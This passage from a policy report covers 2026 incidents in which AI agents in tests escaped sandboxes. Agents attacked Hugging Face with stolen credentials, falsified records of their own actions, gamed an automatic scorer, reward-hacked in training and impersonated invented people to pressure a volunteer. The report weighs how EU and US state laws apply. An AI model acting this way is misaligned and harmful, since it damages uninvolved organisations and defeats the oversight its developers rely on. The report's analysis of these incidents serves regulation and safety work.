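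Nothing in this suggests that the agents set out to hurt Hugging Face. But they were trying to defeat OpenAI's means of learning what its models can do, which is a more serious problem for a regulator than copying answers. Over 90% of the agents already active on the message board joined the attack, even though they acknowledged in their reasoning that it went beyond their task. At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed an interest in falsifying the record of their own actions, and about 7% managed it in small experiments. In the cases METR saw, the agents always said they were falsifying records to trick the automatic scorer, not people. Even so, an inspector would rely on the same kind of record, so a law that depends on developers' logs should require a copy that agents cannot reach. Elsewhere in the attack, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private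 Hugging Face code repository, and gave the change a false, harmless-sounding description that could have misled people.

One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that, in their personal view, the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. There might be no more warnings, for example, if later agents hide their actions better. METR found no agent that had hidden its actions on a large scale, but it could not rule this out.

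METR's investigation has its own weaknesses. The transcripts were too long to read, so the investigators relied heavily on analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. The agreed scope left out how the behaviour arose in training and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work, so the public has only the company's account of both.

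The Hugging Face attack is unlikely to have been a publicity stunt to show off powerful models, because the victim disclosed it before OpenAI did and METR examined more than a thousand transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators had wondered whether this and similar incidents were stunts.

### The other incidents of 2026, by stage

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, the earliest in April, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment.

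The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of production data and continued after recognising that the system was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. It considered that the attack might be real, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic thinks this may mean that newer models behave better, but three incidents are far too few to establish that.

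Something similar happened in Britain in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge on seven models. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent posed as several invented people to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

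| Incident | Stage | Who ran it | How agents reached the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May | Training and other research runs | The developer | Mainly through a flaw in an internal server |
| OpenAI, July | Capability testing | The developer | Through a second flaw in that server |
| Anthropic, from April | Capability testing | The developer and an outside firm | Through a connection left open by mistake |
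| AISI, July | Capability testing | A government body | Through a connection opened on purpose |

The stage at which these cases occurred matters because a law can cover internal use and still miss all of them. For example, California's vetoed SB 1047 exempted use solely for training or reasonable evaluation from its requirement to assess risks. The bill's relevant requirements would have been those on security and incident reporting. A law that applied only to developers would also have missed AISI, which ran its tests itself.

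These incidents are weaker evidence about internal use. The trouble Anthropic's employees had with early versions of Claude Mythos Preview is more direct evidence. The tests also do not show how often released products would behave this way. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale when AISI tested it, but AISI had switched off safeguards that customers cannot remove.

Anthropic found one harmful run in about 23,500, while AISI found one in 12. Test conditions probably explain much of the gap, since AISI set a very hard task, gave every agent internet access and did not tell the agents what was off limits there. A rule based on how often a model misbehaves would therefore have to specify the test conditions.

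### Which predictions have come true

The case for rules before release predates all of these events. In its January 2025 essay, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, METR observes that testing before sale suits products whose main danger is to the buyer, such as cars and toys. A powerful model can also harm people who never bought or used it, even while its developer is still training or storing it. METR compares developing such a model to research on dangerous pathogens, where the law requires strong security long before there is a product.

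The essay warned that agents might pursue unintended goals during training or internal use, and this has now happened in a limited form. People at Hugging Face and the volunteer whom AISI's agent tried to deceive had no part in the tests and had not agreed to any risk. The essay's more alarming examples were agents sabotaging AI research, copying their own weights out of the company and recruiting human supporters. AISI's case comes close to recruiting a human supporter. Anthropic found that none of its models had copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape, and that none was pursuing a goal of its own.

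METR's essay also recommended internal monitoring, better security, and testing models earlier, at least before widespread internal use. But most of the damage in the 2026 incidents happened during tests of dangerous capabilities, so a law that required earlier tests without saying how to contain them could increase the danger it was meant to reduce.

Theft of weights is still a prediction, as far as the public record shows. METR argues that training is harder to undo than use. A company can end the danger from misuse of a model by switching off access, but once the weights exist, someone can steal them even if the company never runs the model again. In the closest event of 2026, outsiders gained access to the restricted Claude Mythos after a chain of security failures at other companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*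 (2026). They used the model but did not get a copy of it. Anthropic had already given selected partners access, so a rule on release could have covered the failure.

The OpenAI incident makes theft of model weights somewhat more plausible. On 19 July, in an episode separate from the Hugging Face attack, agents gained administrator control over part of the company's research computing. This is not evidence that anyone took weights, but it shows that a leading developer's research systems could fail to stop an attacker with roughly the skill that other groups may soon have. OpenAI later moved the research model's weights to restricted storage and began changing their encryption keys.

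METR's essay also warned that employees might misuse a powerful model for ideological or practical reasons. None of the incidents above involved such misuse. Outsiders would find it hard to detect, so the absence of public cases is weak evidence that it does not happen.

In their 2025 paper, Stix and colleagues concentrated on unreleased models that do AI research and set aside most kinds of misuse. In one of their scenarios, a company automates its research with a model it doesn't know is scheming, and the model gains access and resources through that work. In the other, AI research speeds up so much inside one company that the company gains enough power to disrupt democratic institutions before anyone outside notices.

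Both scenarios begin with AI speeding up research, which METR's autumn investigation found was happening at Anthropic. The catastrophes they describe are still predictions. The Hugging Face attack supports one step in the argument, because agents coordinated for weeks on OpenAI's systems while the people running the incident response did not understand what was happening. But the agents discussed their cheating openly in their written reasoning, and a scheming model would have to be much better at hiding its aims.

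Stix and colleagues address their recommendations to companies, not legislators. The recommendations include an internal oversight board, tiered access for staff, and emergency plans drawn up with governments. The researchers also reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts and found that the word "deploy" could often cover use inside a company. It is less clear whether the word would cover tests, which is where most of the 2026 incidents happened.

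### Whether existing law was enough

One reply is that hacking was already illegal and a careless company may already have to pay for the damage its agents do. On this view, the risk of a lawsuit gives every developer a reason to be careful without a regulator choosing its security methods.

Criminal law fits these cases poorly because the American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intent. OpenAI's staff intended to run a test in a closed environment, and nobody at the company told the agents to attack Hugging Face. A negligence claim looks stronger, particularly because on-call staff knew on 27 June that agents had misused the server but still let the run continue.

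But victims can sue only if they know about the harm and can trace it to whoever caused it. Hugging Face noticed the attack, but OpenAI did not establish who was responsible until a week after it ended. Anthropic managed to reach two of its three victims, and neither had detected the break-in. Without Anthropic's voluntary review, they might never have known there was anyone to sue.

Existing law also gave nobody outside OpenAI a chance to intervene in May or June, when agents had escaped their sandboxes but had not yet attacked Hugging Face. Liability may have made OpenAI more careful, but it did not prevent the attack, and it would work even less well for a harm too large for a company to pay for.

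### Whether containment would have been enough

A more serious reply is that rules before release are justified but should be limited to security. On this view, if agents cannot get out of a test environment, it does not matter what they try to do inside it, and the government does not need to interfere in how companies train their models.

Much of the evidence supports this, because it concerns safeguards that do not restrict training. Anthropic regards its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure to make a model act as its developer intends. Closing one internet connection would have prevented them. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since installed, which covers agents' written reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. In preliminary tests, attempts to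 compromise outside systems also fell more than a hundredfold when the models were given the instructions and control software used in OpenAI's public products.

In the first week of July, after OpenAI had rebuilt its server and blocked the known weaknesses, agents got back onto the internet within a day of testing resuming by finding a previously unknown flaw. A fixed list of security requirements would have become outdated, because the original set-up (separate sandboxes, no direct internet access, a controlled source of software) would probably have satisfied a reasonable standard written a year earlier. A containment rule has to become stricter as models get better at breaking out, so a regulator would need the power to update it.

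The law would also need to set out what a developer must do when containment fails. Suppose it had required developers to stop a run as soon as they found that an agent had got past its network restrictions, and not to resume runs of that kind until they understood the cause. The duty would have applied around 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack, and again on 27 June. Such a rule might have done more good than any particular technical barrier, because OpenAI had the relevant information both times.

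Training is the harder part of the question. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news article on the technical report, the company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security. The company reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that agents probed forbidden parts of their environment more often as training went on, because training had rewarded them for it. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received full credit, which made similar behaviour more likely later.

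If training teaches a model to look for ways around its restrictions, containment has to work every time, everywhere the model runs. The habit might also spread to products even if the model itself is never released, because developers often train one model on the outputs of another. This is only a possibility, and METR did not examine whether it was likely with this model.

These findings give a regulator a reason to examine training, but not yet to control it, because they come from the developer, they concern a few training runs, and METR could not check them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that outside researchers should establish whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour and whether the planned remedies address the cause. A full inquiry could take weeks or months. Giving a regulator the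 power to order one would be a modest step, and legislators would learn from the inquiry whether stricter rules on training have any chance of working.

OpenAI now plans to set thresholds for misbehaviour during training. If a model exceeds one, the company will contain it, correct it during the run or fix the problem before the next run. A law could require every large developer to have such thresholds without dictating how it trains. Kelley (2026) reported in August, in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containment to the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill.

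The reply about containment is therefore an argument for one kind of rule over another. Since the first escapes happened during training, even a standard that dealt only with security would have to cover training environments, which would make it a rule on development.

### Keeping tests realistic

Stricter rules could also make tests less useful. A criminal can use the internet and keep trying for days, so a model tested offline, briefly and with its safeguards on may seem less dangerous than it is. AISI allowed internet access and disabled the filters for this reason. In its essay, METR criticizes relying on tests before release but agrees that they are necessary.

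The most informative tests also seem to be the riskiest. OpenAI gave some agents far more computation for reasoning than its customers can buy, and the more an agent had, the more likely it was to join the message board. Agents were also more likely to join when their tasks were hard. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

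Many of the unsolved tasks are probably impossible, because the weakness the agent is supposed to exploit cannot be exploited. Removing these tasks would make a test both safer and more accurate, but this is difficult because testers may not know in advance which tasks are impossible. Removing them also would not solve the whole problem, since some of AISI's agents misbehaved even though they had the instructions they needed to succeed legitimately.

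Safer tests need not be much less realistic. Neither OpenAI's test nor Anthropic's was supposed to give agents access to the open internet, so better containment would not have made either test less realistic. AISI wanted its agents to be able to download tools, which requires much less than unrestricted access. It already applied finer controls in all its other evaluations and is now adding them to this kind.

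Penalties threaten good testing more than containment rules do. Anthropic found its incidents because it chose to search 141,006 runs, and a company that expected a large fine for each discovery would have less reason to search. METR admits that a similar concern, not wanting to deter companies from inviting investigators, influenced some of its judgments about how to draft and redact its report. Legislators could reduce this problem by punishing a developer more heavily for concealing an escape, or for continuing after one, than for the escape itself.

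Lawmakers would also have to decide whether the rules cover outside testers. Irregular supplied the environment in which Anthropic's models reached real companies, and AISI ran its own tests on models whose safeguards the developers had allowed it to disable. Anyone who receives such a model can cause the same harm as its developer, so the duty to contain it should apply to outside testers too, including those that work for a government.

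## The EU AI Act and models that are never released

OpenAI never meant to sell the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The EU AI Act grew out of product safety law, which mostly concerns goods that one party supplies to another. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act also covers a model that a developer keeps for itself. The European Commission's inquiries into the incidents of summer 2026 are the first real test of the question.

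### How a product law came to cover models

Under product safety law, most of a manufacturer's duties begin when a product leaves its premises. Article 3 of the AI Act defines two points at which duties can begin. A company places a system or model on the market when it first makes it available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not it charges. It puts a system into service when it supplies the system for first use, either to a customer or "for own use in the Union". The second definition covers systems that a company builds for itself and never sells.

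Kwon and Casper point out that laws of this type assume that development ends before deployment begins and that danger comes from use by outsiders. Neither assumption fits Claude Mythos Preview, which caused incidents inside Anthropic weeks before any partner had access to it.

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 followed the product model and sorted AI by its use. A system that screens job applicants would face strict duties, while a spam filter would not (Uuk, 2026, *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*). Uuk's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, warned in August 2021 that the draft did not address general-purpose models, which can serve thousands of uses at once. EU governments began working on the problem that November. The European Parliament proposed separate duties for such models in June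 2023, and negotiators agreed on the outline in December. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares a high-risk system to a supersonic aircraft and a general-purpose model to a jet engine, which can be dangerous before anyone knows what it will power.

EU legislators therefore started from much the same principle that Newsom later invoked against SB 1047. Before finishing the Act, they decided that rules on use were not enough, so they kept those rules and added a chapter on models.

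### Duties that reach back into training

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the criteria in the Commission's guidelines are more than 10^23 operations of training computation and an ability to generate language, images or video. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". *AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules* (Mills, 2026) gives the threshold for these as 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the figure in SB 1047.

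A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of discovering that its model has reached this threshold, as WilmerHale's *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. The provider may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also consider factors other than computation, such as test results or market reach, and it can change the threshold as the technology develops. A company can count operations during training, so it may discover that its model has reached the threshold well before release.

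Every provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, inform the firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Uuk notes that open-source providers have to do only the last two, unless their model carries systemic risk. A provider of a systemic-risk model must also report serious incidents, protect the model against cyberattack and test it, including with simulated attacks. The provider has to address risks that include cyber offences and AI acting outside human control.

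A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns these duties into procedures. Nearly a thousand organisations and individuals took part in drafting it. Companies may sign the Code or show that they comply with the duties in some other way. Signatories assess risks "along the entire model lifecycle", and they may continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. The Code also treats the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) adds that the deadline for reporting an incident depends on its severity.

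If a company sells a model, the Act therefore also covers how the company trained it. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a chapter of a legal commentary, warns against confusing this with the question of whether the Act covers models that stay inside the company. Selling a model makes the developer answerable for its conduct, including during training, so a developer that never sells the model may not be answerable at all.

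The Code also requires less of providers for internal models. According to Kwon and Casper, a provider's detailed report on a model is due when it places the model on the market, whereas the main document for an internal system is the company's general safety framework. Providers reassess a model when its capabilities change materially, but they decide which changes are material.

### What the text provides on internal use

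Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) that the Act covers most internal use. Pistillo makes essentially the same case at greater length in a chapter of May 2026, so the two count as one argument. Both Apollo and Pistillo concede that the question is open. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare, likewise warns companies not to assume that the Act exempts in-house models.

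The dispute concerns three provisions and a recital, a passage in a law's preamble that courts use to interpret the articles but that cannot override them.

| Provision | Text | In favour of covering internal use | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 2(1)(a) | The Act applies to providers "placing on the market or putting into service AI systems", and to those "placing on the market general-purpose AI models" | Putting a system into service includes a company's own use | For a model, only placing it on the market counts |
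| Recital 97 | A model that its provider builds into its own system, and puts into service, "should be considered to be placed on the market" | Internal agents are systems built around a model | The recital exempts some "purely internal processes" |
| Article 2(6) | Exempts systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development" | Few internal models have a single purpose | AI research is scientific research |
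| Article 2(8) | Exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before a model or system reaches the market or enters service | The exemption ends when staff start using the system | Testing is exempt, however dangerous |

Pistillo's main argument is that a model doing useful work inside a company is part of a system, because it needs tools, permissions and a harness. When the company lets its European staff use that system, it puts the system into service for its own use. Recital 97 then treats the model as placed on the market, so all the Act's duties for models apply. On this reading, if Anthropic gave employees in an EU office access to Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, the Act would have covered the model from that day.

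The last step of Pistillo's argument is weak because Article 2(1)(a) mentions putting systems into service but not models, which looks deliberate. Article 3(63), which defines general-purpose models, also excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. When Pistillo rejects a broad exemption for research in Recital 109, he cites court rulings against letting a recital depart from an article. A company could use the same principle against his reliance on Recital 97. He would have to persuade a court that Recital 97 only explains what "placing on the market" means and does not expand it.

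He also argues that leaving out internal general-purpose models would be odd, because the Act would then cover internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but not those built on the most capable ones. But he acknowledges that legislators may have wanted lighter rules for general-purpose models, which weakens the argument.

Another sentence of Recital 97, which Pistillo quotes only in a footnote, is better evidence for his side. It exempts a company from the model duties when it uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to supplying others with a product or service, provided that the use does not affect anyone's rights. This exemption would be unnecessary if internal use never counted as market placement. The Commission appears to read the law this way, because its guidelines list a model used for internal processes as an example of market placement.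 *Generally Speaking* (Arnold & Porter, 2025) explains that the guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission's AI Office is the only body that enforces the model chapter, so a company that disagrees may have to challenge it in court.

On this reading, much depends on which internal uses of a model are essential to a product. Writing the product's code probably is, but sorting staff expenses is not. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. Using a model for AI research is harder to classify, because the results reach customers only through the next model.

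### Where science ends and product development begins

A company could also rely on the exemption for science in Article 2(6). The Act does not define scientific research, but Recital 25 distinguishes it from "product-oriented" research. Pistillo looks for the boundary in the EU's chemicals law, where scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and scaling up production counts as product development. By analogy, training a small model to deceive so that researchers can study deception would be science, while building a system that makes the next training run more efficient would be product development.

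The comparison has limits, because the Large Hadron Collider is also science on a huge scale, and EU data protection law counts applied and privately funded work as scientific research. A developer would surely cite that law. It would have more trouble with the words "sole purpose", because a general model that does research and also maintains the company's software has two purposes. The company might get around this by building a dedicated research system on top of a general model. Pistillo leaves open whether the exemption would then apply, since the Act's article refers to "AI systems or AI models" and only the system would have a single purpose.

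### Which reading is stronger

The stronger reading is that the Act covers everyday internal use by staff in Europe. This reading gives "own use" a meaning and explains why Recital 97 needs an exemption, whereas the opposing reading depends mainly on what Article 2(1)(a) leaves out.

A developer's own use counts only if it is "in the Union", and Pistillo accepts that nobody knows how courts will interpret those words. An American developer might avoid the rule by withholding a new model from its European offices. Article 2(1)(c) covers systems abroad whose output is used in the EU, which might include research results shared with European colleagues. But that clause applies to systems rather than models, and the heaviest duties on systems apply to high-risk uses such as credit scoring, so it would do little to bring an AI research agent in California under supervision.

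The companies have the better argument on training and testing, because Article 2(8) explicitly names testing. Even Pistillo thinks the Act excludes activity before any deployment, internal or external. He is unsure only how much of the work counts as activity before deployment, and reinforcement learning could fall on either side. The date when testing ends and internal use begins therefore matters a great deal, and it may be unclear.

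### The timetable, and what agents could do

More than five years passed between the Act's proposal and the first day the Commission could fine a model provider. The table compares the Act's main dates with METR's 50% time horizons. The last two rows extrapolate from the 16-hour horizon of April 2026, using doubling times of seven and four months, so they are only rough estimates.

| Date | Stage of the Act | What agents could do |
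|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission publishes its proposal | Models wrote text but could not carry out long tasks alone |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | Tasks of some minutes, less than the hour that Claude 3.7 Sonnet later reached |
| August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models begin | Tasks of about three and a half hours (GPT-5) |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties and impose fines | Tasks of at least 16 hours (Mythos Preview) |
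| December 2027 | First duties on high-risk uses | Three weeks to three months of work, if trends hold |
| August 2028 | Remaining duties on high-risk uses | Six weeks to a year of work, if trends hold |

The rules on use, which made up the original proposal, will be the last to apply. They were due in August 2026, but legislators postponed them that summer, the first group by sixteen months (Brinsa, 2026, *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*). Legislators added the chapter on models later, but it took effect sooner. Like Colorado's experience, this counts against the idea that regulating use is quick. However, the model chapter had the advantage of affecting far fewer companies, and legislators left most of its detail to the Code, which drafters can revise without amending the Act.

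The Act also entered into force before agents could complete an hour's work. Uuk regards the chapter on models as proof that the legislative process could adapt, and it did up to 2023. But the final text does not directly address agents that act on outside systems during a test, because no such agents existed when negotiators agreed on it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, 3% would be $600 million, far more than SB 1047's penalties for a model that cost $100 million to train.

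The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. The other went to developers that the Commission has not named, and covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself or commission independent experts to do so, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter.

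In The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their summer incidents before disclosing them publicly. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's (2026) account of that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the AI Office had found the documents the companies had provided voluntarily insufficient and sent formal requests. It is unclear whether these requests were made in the August letters or later ones. Without naming the companies, Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible, said on 9 October that the first requests covered, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. By mid-October the Commission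 had established no breach and imposed no penalty.

Both companies sell general-purpose models, so the AI Office can question them about their compliance without first deciding whether the Act covers unreleased models. It would have a much weaker basis for questioning a developer that had never sold anything.

Two other cases show how uncertain the duty to report incidents is. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used a German wiki for software developers as a message board. Four researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). The Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed an incident report. OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, though the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's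 *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

### Whether the Act reached the July attack

The duties on general-purpose models had applied for almost a year when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but they could not be enforced for another three weeks. Whether those duties covered the attack depends partly on which model each agent was running.

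A small minority of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. Article 2(8) exempts only testing done before a model reaches the market. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale in Europe by 11 July, the exemption did not cover it, and OpenAI had to meet all the duties on risk, security and incident reporting for that model's part in the test.

The rest ran on the unreleased research model, to which the Act probably did not apply. Experts consulted by Euronews thought the law does not cover incidents during testing before a model is placed on the market, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. A Commission official disagreed, saying the Act can apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. That is sensible policy but hard to reconcile with Article 2, under which coverage depends on what the provider does with a model, not on the damage that follows.

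The official would have a better argument that the exemption does not cover testing under real-world conditions. But OpenAI intended a closed test, so a court would have to accept that an escape made it a real-world one. The testing exemption would also no longer protect OpenAI if the Commission found that staff in Europe had already been using the research model for their work.

Herbosch and Bastians (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that OpenAI's incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. The mixture of models involved could determine whether an incident is reportable. If every agent had run on the research model, the attack would have done the same damage to Hugging Face but would have had no link to a product on the market.

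Full coverage might not have prevented the attack either. A developer that follows the Code decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable, and OpenAI's on-call staff had decided on 27 June to let the test continue. The escapes in May did no known harm to Hugging Face, so OpenAI could have argued that they were not serious enough to report. A duty to report any escape from a training or test environment, whatever its consequences, would have alerted the AI Office in May. EU legislators would have to narrow the exemption in Article 2(8) to impose that duty on developers of models that never reach the market.

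## Frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 explicitly addresses internal use, so it avoids much of Europe's argument about unreleased models. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same pattern. All three laws require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents to the state. They differ mainly in how quickly a company must report and whether anyone outside the company checks what it says.

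### What SB 53 requires

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

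The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model in one of three ways:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
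- evading the control of its developer or user.

The risk can come from developing or storing a model as well as from using or releasing it, so it can exist without a product.

A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it sets capability thresholds, what safeguards they trigger, and how it uses outside assessors. The framework must also cover the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, links the last requirement to growing concern about systems that evade their controls.

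The company must then comply with its own framework, and the state can penalise it if it does not. But the law does not set a minimum standard, and a company can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A promise not to make internal use of a model that exceeds a certain level of risk would therefore bind the company only until it withdrew the promise.

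A developer must also publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new model. A large developer's report must include a summary of its risk assessments. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

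This example assumes that Claude Mythos Preview exceeded 10^26 operations. When internal use began on 24 February 2026, Anthropic needed a framework explaining how it reviews decisions to use a model extensively inside the company, but it did not have to give the state a report on Mythos Preview. SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, excluding access mainly for developing or evaluating it. The transparency report was therefore due by 7 April, when Anthropic's partners got access, or earlier if the outside pilot users were doing their own work with the model.

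The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can seek it. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue earns that in about 26 minutes, and the EU AI Act's maximum fine for the same company is 600 times as high. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller one that fails to report an incident breaks the law without facing this fine. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that private parties cannot sue over these duties, although whistleblowers can sue over retaliation. The new whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer who came across a problem by chance would have to rely on older, general law.

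### How New York and Illinois differ

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*). According to KPMG, a New York governor can negotiate changes to a bill before signing it, and the legislature then passes those changes separately. Hochul used this procedure to bring the act close to California's SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes the scope of the two laws as largely identical.

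Illinois's legislature sent SB 315 to the governor on 26 June 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the bill as closely mirroring the California and New York laws. Its main addition, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, is that an independent third party must audit large developers. These audits are annual and begin in 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a summary of a law firm's article.

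| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Audits from 2028 |
| Before release | Published framework; transparency report by the day of release | Close to California's, plus registration of developers | Close to California's |
| Internal use | Covered by the framework; summaries to the state every three months or on another schedule | Covered by the framework; quarterly summaries | Close to California's |
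| After release | Incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | Incident reports within 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in danger | Incident reports; yearly outside audit |

The Illinois audit is the only one of these duties that requires someone outside the company to check its claims, and it is the last to begin. If agents' time horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will grow more than twentyfold in the 18 months between the bill's passage and the start of 2028. Tam calls the audits compliance audits, so an auditor may be able to confirm that a company followed its framework without judging whether the framework was strict enough.

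Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, think the laws' convergence matters more than their differences. Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts also rely on published safety frameworks, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. OpenAI has endorsed "reverse federalism", in which matching state laws serve as a national standard.

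AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a conservative think tank's comparison of the three laws, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That pace is a good reason to let companies write their own frameworks, but a weaker reason to leave them unsure which incidents they must report.

### Whether OpenAI owed a report on the July attack

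SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The table applies them to the attack, assuming the models involved were trained using more than 10^26 operations.

| A critical safety incident is | What happened in July | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, or change or theft of, a frontier model's weights that results in death or injury | Agents took credentials, private data and code; nobody is known to have been hurt | No |
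| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | A cyberattack without human oversight, but no known harm near 50 casualties or $1 billion | No |
| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control of the agents, but nobody is known to have been hurt | No |
| A model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents tried to fool OpenAI's scorer, and some falsified records | Arguable |

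The fourth clause applies only if all of its several parts are met. The agents' main aim was to fool OpenAI's automatic scorer, one of the company's ways of monitoring them. OpenAI could argue that the agents meant to trick a program rather than a person, and that escaping through a flaw in a server is not deception. The false description that an agent attached to malicious code might have misled people, but those people worked at Hugging Face, not OpenAI.

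The exception for tests would probably not help OpenAI, because ExploitGym was designed to elicit attacks on test programs, not deception of the company running it. It is less clear whether the incident showed an increase in catastrophic risk. Some 700 agents attacked another company without supervision, which suggests that the risk had grown, but SB 53 counts only a very high level of harm as catastrophic, and nobody has shown how close these agents were to causing it.

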